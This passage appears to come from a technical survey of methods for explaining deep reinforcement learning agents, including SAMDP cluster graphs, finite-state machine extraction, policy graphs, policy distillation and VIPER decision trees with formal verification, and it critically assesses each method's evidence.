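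The program then estimates three things for each pair of clusters from the recordings. The length of a skill, $k$, is the average number of game states between entering $c_i$ and leaving it for $c_j$. The reward is the average discounted total collected on the way:

$$R_s^{\sigma}=\mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_{t+k}\mid s_t=s,\sigma\right]$$

The transition probability $P_{i,j}$ is the share of departures from $c_i$ that end in $c_j$. Each skill has a single destination by definition, so these probabilities describe how often the agent uses each skill.

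The probabilities are not all 0 or 1, even though the games are deterministic and a DQN's own choice is always the action with the highest estimate. Baram and colleagues give two reasons. A cluster may contain several different situations that call for different skills. The agent also acted at random 5% of the time, so it had only about an 8% chance of getting through a 50-step skill without a random action.

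The program ignores visits to a cluster that last less than two steps and deletes arrows with a probability below 0.1. The researchers take the small number of arrows in the finished graphs as a sign that the agent's behaviour is well organised, but deleting the low-probability arrows is enough to limit each cluster to ten outgoing arrows. It also removes rare events, so if the agent lost a life on one in 20 departures from a cluster, the graph would not show it.

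### Calculating what each cluster is worth

The finished model assigns each cluster a value, which one can compare with the network's estimates. Suppose there are two clusters, A and B, plus the end of the game.

| From | To | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.75 | 4 |
| A | End | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | A | 0.5 | 10 |
| B | End | 0.5 | 6 |

Let the discount be 0.6 per skill, which is what a skill of about 51 steps gives when $\gamma=0.99$. The average immediate reward is $0.75\times4=3$ from A and $0.5\times10+0.5\times6=8$ from B. The value of a cluster is this reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next, and the end of the game is worth nothing:

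$$v_A=3+0.6\times0.75\,v_B,\qquad v_B=8+0.6\times0.5\,v_A$$

Substituting one equation into the other gives $v_A\approx7.63$ and $v_B\approx10.29$. For any number of clusters, the same reasoning gives $v=r+\gamma^kPv$, and therefore

$$v=(I-\gamma^kP)^{-1}r$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Because skills differ in length, each $P_{i,j}$ needs the discount for its own skill.

Ben Zrihem and colleagues, Baram and colleagues, and Zahavy and colleagues all print this formula with a plus sign instead of the minus. In the example, the plus sign would make A worth −0.69, which is impossible when no reward is negative. They report a good match between the model's values and the network's, which suggests that the mistake is only in the printed formula, but anyone reimplementing the method from the papers would get the wrong values.

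### Choosing among 77 settings

The analyst chooses the number of clusters and the width of the time window. Baram and colleagues tried all 77 combinations of 15 to 25 clusters and windows of 1 to 7. They found smaller models too simple and larger ones too cumbersome to analyse. They chose between the candidates using four criteria.

*Value error* measures how far the model's values are from the network's. For the network's side of the comparison, the researchers average its estimates over all the states in a cluster:

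$$\mathrm{VMSE}=\frac{\lVert v^{DQN}-v^{SAMDP}\rVert}{\lVert v^{DQN}\rVert}$$

If the network's averages for A and B were 8 and 10, the value error of the example would be about 0.04.

*Inertia* is the sum of squared distances from each point to its cluster's centre. K-means is designed to reduce this sum. Low inertia means compact clusters.

The *intensity factor* compares steps that stay inside a cluster with steps that leave it. Baram and colleagues define it as the ratio of staying to leaving steps, so larger is better. Zahavy and colleagues use the inverse ratio and minimise it. A cluster with 95 staying steps and 5 leaving steps scores 19 by the first definition and about 0.05 by the second. Both definitions favour long skills, but the values are not comparable across the papers.

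*Entropy* measures how unpredictable the next cluster is. The formula resembles the one that Yasui and colleagues later used for their running robot, with the number of states in each cluster, $|C_i|$, as its weight:

$$e=-\sum_i|C_i|\sum_jP_{i,j}\log P_{i,j}$$

In the example, the departures from A have an entropy of 0.81 bits and those from B have an entropy of 1 bit. A cluster with a single exit would contribute 0 bits.

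These criteria conflict. Baram and colleagues found that a narrow window produced compact clusters with complicated transitions between them, while a wide window simplified the transitions but scattered the clusters. They ranked all the settings on each of the four criteria and chose the one whose worst rank was best. The earlier version by Ben Zrihem and colleagues fixed the settings at 20 clusters and a window of 2, and used entropy alone to choose between repeated runs.

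### What the graphs showed and how well they fit

The finished graph shows each cluster as the average of its screen images. In the Breakout graph by Ben Zrihem and colleagues, one cluster has a sharp average image and a single main exit, and they identify it with carving the left tunnel. Two others have blurred images and many exits. The Pacman clusters correspond to parts of the maze, such as the north-west corner. Zahavy and colleagues report that the Breakout graph recovered most of the structure they had previously found by hand. This agreement is useful, but both analyses used the same kind of map, so an error in the map could affect both.

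Baram and colleagues compared their chosen model with 10,000 models built from random clusters, and none of the random models scored better on any criterion. Random clusters are a very weak baseline. K-means is designed to reduce inertia, so it will beat random assignment on that criterion whatever the data. The other criteria are not much harder tests, because a game state usually resembles the one before it, and so almost any division of the map into connected regions will produce long stays and few exits. As with the maps read by hand, raw screen images or an untrained network would be a more demanding baseline, because they would show how much of the order comes from the game itself.

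The model's values closely tracked the network's. This is better evidence because the model calculates its values from recorded rewards and transitions, so they could have disagreed with the network's estimates. The agreement shows that the network's estimates are roughly consistent with the rewards the agent later receives.

The researchers also asked whether the model could identify good moves. From each cluster, they took the exit with the highest reward plus discounted future value. In most clusters, games in which the agent left by this exit more often also had higher total rewards, and the preferred exits matched the transitions in the best games more closely than those in the worst. But the agent cannot necessarily choose its exit. In the example, the preferred exit from B leads to A, worth $10+0.6\times7.63\approx14.6$ compared with 6 for ending the game. If games end at B because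 an enemy shoots the agent, it could not have chosen to go to A instead. Ben Zrihem and colleagues say that their model describes only the rewards and transitions that the DQN's own policy produces. It contains no information about what would have happened had the agent played differently, so the correlation may mean little more than that games that went well had high scores.

### The eject experiment

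The SAMDP's most practical use is as a warning system. Baram and colleagues had in mind an agent that, like an autopilot, hands control to a person when it gets into difficulty.

They fitted a model to 100 games and kept 60 others for testing. From the fitting games they made two tables of transition probabilities, one using only the highest-scoring games and the other only the lowest-scoring. During a test game, the program assigned each new state to the nearest cluster and calculated how probable the moves so far were under each table. When they became more probable under the low-scoring table, the program pressed "eject" to stop the game. Suppose the agent goes from cluster B to cluster A 80% of the time in high-scoring games and 40% of the time in low-scoring ones. A single move from B to anywhere else is then three times as likely under the low-scoring table, 0.6 against 0.2.

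| Game | Mean score, all test games | Mean score, games not ejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | +36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | +20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | +4.7% |

The program raised the average score by leaving out the ejected games, which nobody took over. Baram and colleagues describe this as a performance improvement, but the agent did not play any better. If the program ejected half of the Breakout games, that half must have averaged 186 points.

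The result shows that transitions between clusters carry some information about how a game will turn out, at least in Breakout and Seaquest. How useful that information would be to a human operator depends on how many games the program stopped, how many of those would have recovered, and how early the warnings came, none of which the papers report. A warning one second before the ball drops past the paddle is too late. The researchers also did not try simpler alarms, such as stopping the game when the network's own value estimate falls below a threshold, so the experiment cannot show that the clusters are needed.

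### What the graph can miss

The calculations treat the model as Markovian, though Baram and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be. In the two-cluster example, this assumption fails badly without affecting the values.

For example, 100 games might start in A. In 40 of them the game ends there. In the other 60, the agent goes to B, back to A, to B again, and then the game ends. Counting the moves gives exactly the probabilities in the table above: 120 of the 160 departures from A lead to B, and 60 of the 120 departures from B lead back to A. From these probabilities, the model predicts that about 14 games in 100 will follow the route A, B, A, B, end, but 60 do. It also predicts that some games will reach B three times, which never happens. Yet its values for A and B are within 0.1% of the true averages. A low value error is therefore weak evidence that the arrows, read in sequence, describe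 what the agent does.

The graph also reveals little about what happens inside a skill. It may show that the agent goes from one digging cluster to another, but not how it moves the paddle to get there, and Baram and colleagues note that they could not tell whether skills starting in different clusters were the same behaviour. Since the model contains no joystick moves, nobody can run it in place of the network to see what the model gets wrong.

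### Finite-state machines that play the game

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, built small models that can play games themselves. They worked with recurrent networks, which carry a memory vector from one step to the next instead of receiving a stack of four frames. They wanted to produce a Moore machine, which consists of a list of numbered states, each with a fixed action, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and observation.

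To get there, they trained a small network called a quantized bottleneck to copy the memory vector while squeezing it through a layer whose units can only take the values −1, 0 and 1. They trained another to do the same for the features that the network extracts from the screen. Ordinary activation functions make the value 0 hard to learn, so they used one that is flat around zero:

$$\phi(x)=1.5\tanh(x)+0.5\tanh(-3x)$$

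They then inserted both bottlenecks into the original network and, when this made it play worse, trained the combined network to reproduce the original's action probabilities. A layer of 64 such units has about $3\times10^{30}$ possible settings, but the Pong agent used fewer than 400. Each setting that occurred became a state of the machine, and a standard algorithm merged logically equivalent states.

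Koul and colleagues first tested the method on artificial tasks that required different kinds of memory and had known right answers. It recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 runs. The Atari results were more mixed. The ranges below cover four bottleneck sizes.

| Game | Original network's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
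| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

The machine can play the game, so its failures are visible, whereas a SAMDP could omit a rare moment of play without anyone noticing. In Breakout, the machine cleared the first screen but never pressed the button that starts the second, because the bottlenecks had reproduced that rare moment poorly.

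The machines also show how the networks use memory. In Pong, the next state depends only on the current observation, so the agent needs no memory. In Bowling and Freeway, the machine has only one observation symbol, so the agent ignores the screen. The Freeway agent only moves up. The Bowling agent plays a fixed opening and then repeats a loop of actions, a pattern that Koul and colleagues say is hard to spot by watching the agent play.

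### How much the agent's observations matter

Two of the same researchers soon found that even a three-state machine was not easy to understand. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) shows four Pong frames that look quite different to a person but all lead to the same state. The merging algorithm preserves the machine's behaviour but does not take account of what the states mean. In the Pacman machine, a single merged state covers both moments when a ghost is close and moments when there is no threat.

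Danesh and colleagues therefore went back to the large, unmerged machine and simplified only its diagram. They drew each long chain of states without branches as one arrow and combined parallel arrows between the same two states. This leaves the decision points, where the next state depends on the agent's observation. One Pong machine had 384 states but only two decision points.

They then tested whether these decisions mattered. At each decision point, they removed the least-used branch first, made the machine take the most common branch instead, and measured the score. If the score didn't drop, they left the branch out. In all seven Atari games, they could remove every decision without losing any points. One Space Invaders machine went from 102 decision points to none, leaving a fixed list of actions that plays the game without using any input from the screen.

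In Pong, the agent chose between three nearly identical loops at one point in each round, and its choice depended on the parts of the image showing the ball and the tips of the paddles. The ball starts in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the network had learned a separate routine for each, though either routine wins the point. The choice therefore does not show that the agent was tracking the ball.

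Because the games were deterministic, any successful game can be replayed move for move, so a fixed list of actions is bound to exist. Danesh and colleagues accept this objection, but reply that a network's own machine won't necessarily reduce to such a list, branch by branch. Their experiment shows that the agents didn't need their observations in these unchanging games, but not that they would ignore the screen if the game varied. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole from random starting positions, two decision points remained, and both respond sensibly to the pole's speed. In a simulated moon landing, 184 of 195 remained. When the researchers made the Atari games random, the machines mostly split into large numbers of states that differed from one game to the next, and the method no longer gave a readable result.

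These findings are directly relevant to the SAMDP, even though the main experiments used another training method. Danesh and colleagues got the same result with R2D2, a much stronger recurrent descendant of the DQN that scored over 380,000 on Seaquest. The SAMDP studies also used deterministic games, which strengthens the suspicion that the Pacman agent memorised its fixed route around the corners.

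### Exact scores for extracted controllers

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) calculate a controller's score exactly, whereas Koul and colleagues had to measure their machines' scores by playing games. They study tasks that have a complete mathematical model but show the agent only part of the situation, such as steering a drone past obstacles. They replace the recurrent network with a controller that has a few memory states, so that the task and the controller together form a Markov chain. They then calculate the chain's value with the same kind of equation as the SAMDP's, but use the true transition probabilities instead of counts from recordings.

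They also fix three weaknesses in the earlier bottlenecks. Because each unit takes one of three values, the number of possible memory states grows exponentially with the number of units. The memory also cannot update at random, and the usual training shortcut for rounded values gives biased gradients. Their replacement has one unit per memory state, so the analyst sets the size of the controller directly, and it learns the probability of moving to each state.

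On a drone task with 520,000 states, the recurrent network reached its goal in 61% of simulations, and a controller with three memory states had an exact success probability of 58%. A leading conventional solver achieved 40%. The conventional solver did better on one of the smaller problems. In a harder setting, where one controller must handle many versions of a task, some controllers performed much worse than their networks. Hudák and colleagues attributed one of these gaps to the limited memory, because the same architecture without the rounding matched the original network.

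A controller with only three memory states can still be too large for a person to understand, because it picks each action from both its memory state and its current observation. One of the tasks has 158,000 possible observations, so the full table may have up to 474,000 rows, though a program can check it. The method also requires a complete model of the task, which researchers don't have in usable form for Atari games.

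### Graphs whose nodes have a stated meaning

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, object that the 2016 maps rely on a person to form the groups and work out what their members share. The SAMDP automated the grouping, but it gives each cluster an average image and no description. Topin and Veloso's abstract policy graph automates both steps, provided that a list of yes-or-no features describes each state.

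The algorithm first groups states by the action the agent takes in them. It then asks how much each feature matters to the value within a group:

$$I_f=(q_{f0}-q_{f1})\sqrt{p_{f0}\,p_{f1}}$$

Here $q_{f0}$ and $q_{f1}$ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and $p_{f0}$ and $p_{f1}$ are their shares of the group. If states with a feature have an average value of 10, states without it have an average value of 4, and each make up half the group, the absolute value of the importance is 3. The program splits the group with the largest absolute importance and repeats this until no importance exceeds a threshold. Every final group has an exact membership rule, such as "all states in which the agent has items 2 and 3".

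The formula can miss rare features. If only 1% of the states in the example had the feature, its importance would drop to about 0.6. That is below the threshold of 1 that Topin and Veloso used, so the program would not split the group. In Seaquest, the rare states with a diver on board could be left in a larger group this way.

Topin and Veloso tested how well the graph predicts, which the SAMDP studies did not do directly. They used an invented factory in which some items require others, with 32,768 states for 15 items. Given data from a tenth of the non-final states, the graph correctly predicted whether a feature mattered in a given state more than 93% of the time. Its forecasts of the agent's later actions were consistently correct when the factory was deterministic. When items could disappear at random, forecasts further ahead were steadily less accurate, as one would expect if the Markov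 assumption is only roughly true. The graphs stayed small even for problems with a billion states. However, the policies came from an exact planning method, so the experiment involved no neural network, and applying the method to Atari screens would first require hand-made features like those in the 2016 case studies.

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) also builds its nodes from readable statements about the situation. The method needs only observed behaviour and assumes nothing about the agent's internals, so it applies to agents whose activations are unavailable but can't reveal what a network represents. Automatically generated statements may also be hard to understand, according to the paper.

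### The same graph for robots and language models

The SAMDP's closest recent relative is *Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026), which applies a similar approach to robot arms. It records a robot's attempts at a task, averages the network's activations over short time windows, reduces their dimensions with UMAP and clusters them with K-means. As in the SAMDP, arrows show how often one cluster follows another. The graph adds two end nodes, success and failure, and colours each cluster by the share of attempts passing through it that succeeded. A vision-language model captions the clusters, and clicking on a cluster plays its videos.

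Bauer and colleagues also offer a prefix tree, which avoids the Markov assumption. Each node stands for the whole route so far, so a second visit to B is a different node from the first. In the 100 imaginary games above, a prefix tree would show all 60 long games correctly. The drawing is larger, though, because the tree needs a new branch for every order in which the robot does things. By default, the program hides branches that fewer than 2% of attempts follow, so rare failures can still be missing from the drawing.

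In a more demanding test than the comparison with random clusters, Bauer and colleagues used the graphs to estimate how far along a robot was in its task. Across 43 datasets, this cut the average error by 53.5% relative to the best existing method. They also asked 18 people to study 60 attempts at each of three tasks and decide which extra demonstrations the robot needed. Sixteen preferred the graph to a video browser, and participants rated the work as 37.6% less effort with the graph. But the graph did not improve their decisions, which Bauer and colleagues could check because they had retrained the robot on every option in advance.

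*Divergent Paths* (2026) applies the same construction to language-model agents. It takes up to 50 attempts at one task, clusters the individual steps by the agent's action and what it observed, and treats each attempt as a path through the resulting graph, from which a classifier predicts whether the attempt will succeed. For a set of medical diagnosis tasks, the researchers removed the last step of every attempt before clustering, because the agent's final diagnosis reveals the graded answer. Baram and colleagues describe no such precaution for their eject button, although the DQN maps put the final moments of a game in separate clusters.

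## Imitation experiments: distilling the policy into a smaller network or a decision tree

Policy distillation produces a model that can play the game, unlike a SAMDP, which only summarises recorded play. A researcher trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the choices of a trained network, the teacher, and then lets the student play on its own. If the student is readable, such as a short list of rules, a person can study the rules in the hope that they also describe the teacher.

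A student can be judged as a substitute for its teacher by its score, which measures how well it plays, and by its fidelity, the share of game states in which it chooses the same action as the teacher. Many of the experiments report only one of these measures, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other.

### Copying a network into a smaller network

Rusu and colleagues distilled DQNs for ten Atari games to save computation and to combine several games in one network, not to explain the DQNs. For each student, the teacher played 500 hours of the game, taking 5% of its actions at random for variety. A memory stored the screen contents and the teacher's Q-value for every action. The student learned only from these records, which contained no rewards.

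It is not obvious what the student should copy. Rusu and colleagues compared three losses. The simplest asks the student to match all the Q-values, where $\mathbf{q}_i^T$ and $\mathbf{q}_i^S$ are the teacher's and the student's lists for state $i$:

$$L_{\mathrm{MSE}}=\sum_i\lVert\mathbf{q}_i^T-\mathbf{q}_i^S\rVert^2$$

Suppose the teacher gives three actions the values 2.00, 2.01 and 1.90, so it takes the second. A student that outputs 2.01, 2.00 and 1.90 has a squared error of only 0.0002 but takes the wrong action. Another student that outputs 2.50, 2.51 and 2.40 has a squared error of 0.75 but takes the right action. Near ties like this are common in Atari games because a single move lasts a fraction of a second and rarely changes the total future reward by much.

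The second loss ignores the values and asks only for the teacher's favourite action, $a_{i,best}$:

$$L_{\mathrm{NLL}}=-\sum_i\log P(a_i=a_{i,best}\mid x_i)$$

With this loss, the student learns that the second action is right and that the first is as wrong as the third. But the teacher's values are estimates, and a lead of 0.01 may be due to chance in training. Rusu and colleagues warn that such a loss can amplify the teacher's noise.

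Their third loss is a compromise. It first turns the teacher's Q-values into probabilities with a softmax function, whose temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences count:

$$p_a=\frac{\exp(q_a/\tau)}{\sum_b\exp(q_b/\tau)}$$

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 2.00 | 2.01 | 1.90 |
| Probability at $\tau=1$ | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Probability at $\tau=0.01$ | 0.27 | 0.73 | almost 0 |

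The student then minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure of mismatch that t-SNE uses, between these probabilities and its own:

$$L_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_i\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}_i^T}{\tau}\right)\ln\frac{\operatorname{softmax}(\mathbf{q}_i^T/\tau)}{\operatorname{softmax}(\mathbf{q}_i^S)}$$

At a temperature of 1, the three actions look almost equally good, so the student can learn little from the targets. At 0.01, it can learn to avoid the third action and to prefer the second to the first, though not with certainty. People who distil image classifiers usually raise the temperature instead, because the classifiers' outputs tend to put nearly all the probability on one class and a higher temperature spreads more of it to the others. Rusu and colleagues tried 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and 0.01 worked best.

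As a side effect of this choice, the student's outputs no longer estimate reward, and nobody can read an expected score from them. They pass through a softmax without a temperature, so they have to differ by 1.00 instead of 0.01 to reproduce 0.27 and 0.73.

For the comparison of losses, each student had the same architecture as its teacher. The percentages give its score relative to the DQN's.

| Game | DQN score | All Q-values | Best action only | Sharpened probabilities |
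|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 303.9 | 33.9% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| Freeway | 25.8 | 99.4% | 101.4% | 103.5% |
| Pong | 16.2 | 94.4% | 94.9% | 100.9% |
| Q\*bert | 4,589.8 | 122.2% | 147.6% | 155.0% |

Rusu and colleagues then used the sharpened probabilities to train student networks with about 25%, 7% and 4% of the DQN's parameters. The average below is a geometric mean over all ten games, so doubling one score and halving another cancel out.

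| Game | 428,000 parameters | 113,000 parameters | 62,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 105.6% | 98.1% | 78.6% |
| Q\*bert | 129.6% | 130.6% | 107.9% |
| Seaquest | 142.7% | 163.5% | 137.4% |
| Space Invaders | 78.6% | 49.4% | 20.9% |
| Mean of ten games | 108.3% | 101.7% | 83.9% |

The averages conceal a lot. The middle student matches the DQN overall but loses half its score on Space Invaders.

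The students also passed a test in which each game began from one of 100 positions that a human expert had reached. Many Atari experiments omit this test, which prevents a student from succeeding by replaying a memorised opening. It matters because Danesh and colleagues' machines played unchanging games without using the screen.

The distillation results show mainly that the teacher's final policy needs far fewer parameters than learning it did. A small DQN that learns the game from scratch does considerably worse than a large one. Rusu and colleagues suggest that the large network needs its capacity because it has to represent a series of policies before it reaches the final one. If so, the finished behaviour is less complicated than the 1.7 million parameters imply, which makes it more reasonable to look for a short description. The small network doesn't provide one, because it still has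 at least 62,000 parameters with no individual meaning. Explaining why it moved left requires the same maps and saliency pictures as before.

### When the student outscores the teacher

On Q\*bert, the full-size student scored 7,113 points against 4,590 for the DQN. Rusu and colleagues see distillation as a kind of regularisation, in which the student learns the regular part of the teacher's behaviour and leaves out some of the noise. They took the DQN scores from earlier publications, so the particular network used as teacher could also explain some of the gap.

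A student that reliably outscores its teacher must be following a different policy, one that chooses different actions in at least some of the states where the teacher goes wrong. Someone who studied the Q\*bert student to find the DQN's weaknesses could therefore miss the mistakes that the student no longer makes. Rusu and colleagues did not report how often their students agreed with the teachers, so the size of the difference is unknown.

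### VIPER: from a network to a decision tree

A decision tree is a more promising student if people need to read the result. It asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is above a certain height, and each path through the questions ends at a leaf that names an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method for extracting such trees from trained networks. Its main aim was to prove properties of the trees, and readability was secondary.

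A student that learns only from its teacher's games has a problem once it plays by itself. Suppose it departs from the teacher's choice in 1% of states. It then has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a departure, and after a departure it may reach states that the teacher never visited. It has no examples of what to do there, so it makes further mistakes. An earlier algorithm called DAgger solves this by letting the student play and asking the teacher afterwards what it would have done. VIPER builds on DAgger as follows:

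1. The teacher plays a batch of games, and the program records every state with the teacher's action.
2. The program draws a training set from the records, favouring states in which a mistake would be costly, and fits a tree to it.
3. The tree plays the next batch of games. The program runs the teacher on every state the tree reaches and adds these states, with the teacher's actions, to the records.
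4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, always keeping the old records.
5. It returns whichever of the trees did best in testing.

In step 2, the chance of drawing a state is proportional to

$$\tilde\ell(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of following the teacher and the second term is the value of the worst available action. Imagine a Pong state in which the ball is far away and the three moves are worth 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88. The weight is 0.02. In another state the ball is about to pass the paddle, and the moves are worth 0.90, 0.20 and −1.00, which gives a weight of 1.90. The second state is 95 times as likely to enter the training set, so the tree spends its questions on the moments that decide a rally. The weight does look at the worst action even when nobody would confuse it with the best. A state with values of 0.90, 0.90 and −1.00 also gets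 1.90, although it makes no difference which of the first two moves the tree picks.

### What the performance bound promises

The weighting comes out of an exact result about imitation. Let $J(\pi)$ be minus the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect over $T$ steps, so that lower is better, and let $\pi^*$ be the teacher. Then

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_t^{(\pi)}}\left[V_t^{(\pi^*)}(s)-Q_t^{(\pi^*)}(s,\pi(s))\right]$$

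The average is over the states that the student itself reaches at time $t$. A student's total shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls from its individual choices, each calculated as if the teacher made every later choice. A choice that agrees with the teacher's adds nothing to the total, and any other choice adds at most $\tilde\ell(s)$.

From this, Bastani and colleagues derive a bound for a method they call Q-DAgger. After enough rounds, at least one of the students $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with high probability,

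$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T\varepsilon_N+\tilde O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the average weighted error of the best single student of the permitted kind on the states from all $N$ rounds, and the last term hardly grows with the length of the game. The corresponding bound for DAgger counts every disagreement equally and multiplies the error by $u$, the most reward that a single wrong move can lose. In a task like balancing a pole, one wrong move can lose all the remaining reward, so $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound then grows with the square of the game's length.

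The guarantee does not cover VIPER's trees. Its proof requires a convex loss, meaning one without misleading dips where the fitting procedure can get stuck, and the loss for fitting a decision tree isn't convex. Bastani and colleagues say that VIPER is a heuristic based on the method with the proof. The proof also assumes the teacher's true Q-function, while a DQN supplies estimates. The number of rounds required grows with $T^2$, where $T$ is the number of steps in a game. For 1,000 steps, that is of the order of a million rounds before other factors are included, but they ran only 80 for Pong. The bound is a good reason for the algorithm's design, but the evidence that the algorithm works comes from experiments.

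### A Pong tree with 769 nodes

In Atari Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the teacher DQN averaged a perfect 21 over 50 games. VIPER extracted a tree with 769 nodes that also averaged 21. The same procedure without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes to reach that average.

| Score reached | Nodes needed with VIPER | Nodes needed with unweighted DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
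| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A tree with 127 nodes loses about one point per game, and removing that loss takes six times as many nodes.

The tree's inputs are the position and speed of the ball and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk of the agent's paddle, which a separate step extracts from the images. (Bastani and colleagues count seven inputs but list eight.) They consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, since a proof usually requires a description in such terms anyway. But it seriously limits the tree as an explanation of the DQN, because the tree does not show how the network gets from pixels to a decision, and the network could be relying on something odd in that step. The tree also has no input for the opponent's paddle. It wins without one, so good play does not require that information, but the DQN may still use it.

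### What a proof about the tree covers

Trees are easy to check because each leaf applies to a box of inputs, whose sides are the thresholds in the questions leading to that leaf. Bastani and colleagues checked robustness, the largest amount by which all the inputs can change without changing the action. They computed it as the smallest distance from the current state to the box of any leaf with a different action. This took under three seconds for each of five random Pong states. Reluplex, a program for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states for a network with the same inputs, and had not finished on the fifth after an hour. Robustness alone is little evidence of quality, since a tree that always moves up is perfectly robust.

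Proving that the tree never loses requires exact rules for how the game unfolds, which Bastani and colleagues did not have for Atari Pong. They instead wrote a toy version with a wall in place of the opponent, trained a network on it with a method other than deep Q-learning, and extracted a 31-node tree from that network. Both the network and the tree scored a perfect 250 over 50 games.

The proof works by induction. The playing area is 20 units high and the ball moves at least 1 unit vertically per step, so a full trip down and back takes at most 40 steps. If a ball that starts in the upper half is always back there within 40 steps, it will keep returning forever. The tree and the rules of the game both consist of linear formulas that apply in different regions, so the claim can be written as one large logical formula. The solver Z3 then searches for a starting position that makes the formula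 false.

Z3 found a counterexample: when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. This problem had not appeared in fifty test games, all played perfectly. Bastani and colleagues located the poor decision and added a question at the top of the tree that leads to a safer action. Z3 then found no further counterexamples. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also fixed the problem. Each check took less than five seconds.

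The original network did not have this fault, although Bastani and colleagues say in a footnote that they cannot know whether it has others. The extraction introduced the mistake, so a flaw in the tree is not evidence of a flaw in the network. A proof about the tree does not apply to the network either. The researchers repaired the tree so that it provably never loses, but the network could still lose from a position in which it acts differently from the tree.

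In their experiments with cart-pole, the pole-balancing task, a tree with a single question was enough for a perfect score. But neither the tree nor the network was stable in the engineer's sense of settling to the upright position, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. To get a provably stable tree, they had to use a conventional controller as the teacher instead of the network.

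### Proofs about drones, and how far they transfer

Recent work has tried to measure the gap between tree and network. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, study teams of drones that exchange messages while searching a grid for targets. The method of extraction is similar, although the teachers are not DQNs. For a team of five, each drone's tree agreed with its network in 97.9% of held-out states. A probabilistic model checker then tested the trees against 18 requirements, and they met 16, including all five on safety.

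To carry a result over to the networks, Farooq and Iqbal first derive a worst case. Suppose tree and network disagree in a share $\varepsilon$ of states, a mission lasts $H$ steps, and the tree has a probability $\hat p$ of a collision. The network's probability $p_\theta$ then satisfies

$$p_\theta\le\hat p+H\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon=0.021$ and $H=200$, the right-hand side is about 4.2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. For the bound to add no more than one percentage point over 200 steps, the tree would have to agree with the network 99.995% of the time.

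They therefore ran the networks themselves through 10,000 simulated missions.

| Event | Tree, by model checking | Network, by simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| At least one target found | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets found | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The safety figures are close because only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two squares, while 68% occurred in crowded areas where messages matter most. But the simulation also measures the networks directly, so the proof adds little to what is known about their collision rate. The proof is mainly useful to someone who intends to use the trees to fly drones.

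*From Black Box to Executable Logic* gives a similar bound in terms of reward. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) distils policies into ordered lists of logical rules and proves that a student loses at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,\varepsilon^{\dagger}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with a teacher that always takes its top-rated action. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\varepsilon^{\dagger}$ is the share of the teacher's states in which the two disagree, with later states discounted. In a finite problem a program can compute this share exactly, which makes the bound a certificate instead of an estimate. A student that never disagrees loses nothing. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, however, a disagreement rate of just 1% already allows a loss of 200. That is the whole distance between the best and the worst possible discounted total.

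### How fidelity and score come apart

These bounds are so loose because they must allow for every disagreement falling in the worst possible place. Bastani and colleagues built an artificial problem where this happens. The agent starts in the middle of a row of 21 squares. The teacher walks nine squares left, then turns down to a prize worth 33. The right end of the row holds a prize worth 32.5, and the left end holds nothing. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher in 10 of the 11 squares it visits but misses the turn and earns nothing, while a student that always goes right agrees in only 1 of its 11 squares and earns 32.5.

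Something similar happens with Atari agents. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, fit decision trees and two kinds of regression to agents that play MsPacman and RoadRunner. In RoadRunner, a tree distilled from a DQN chose the same action as the DQN in only 54.7% of states but scored slightly higher. In MsPacman, a regression model matched its teacher, a network trained by a different method, in 82.9% of states but played badly. The RoadRunner tree's low agreement may be partly because Qian and Zhao fitted the simpler models only to states on the boundary between two actions, and RoadRunner has just 153 of these.

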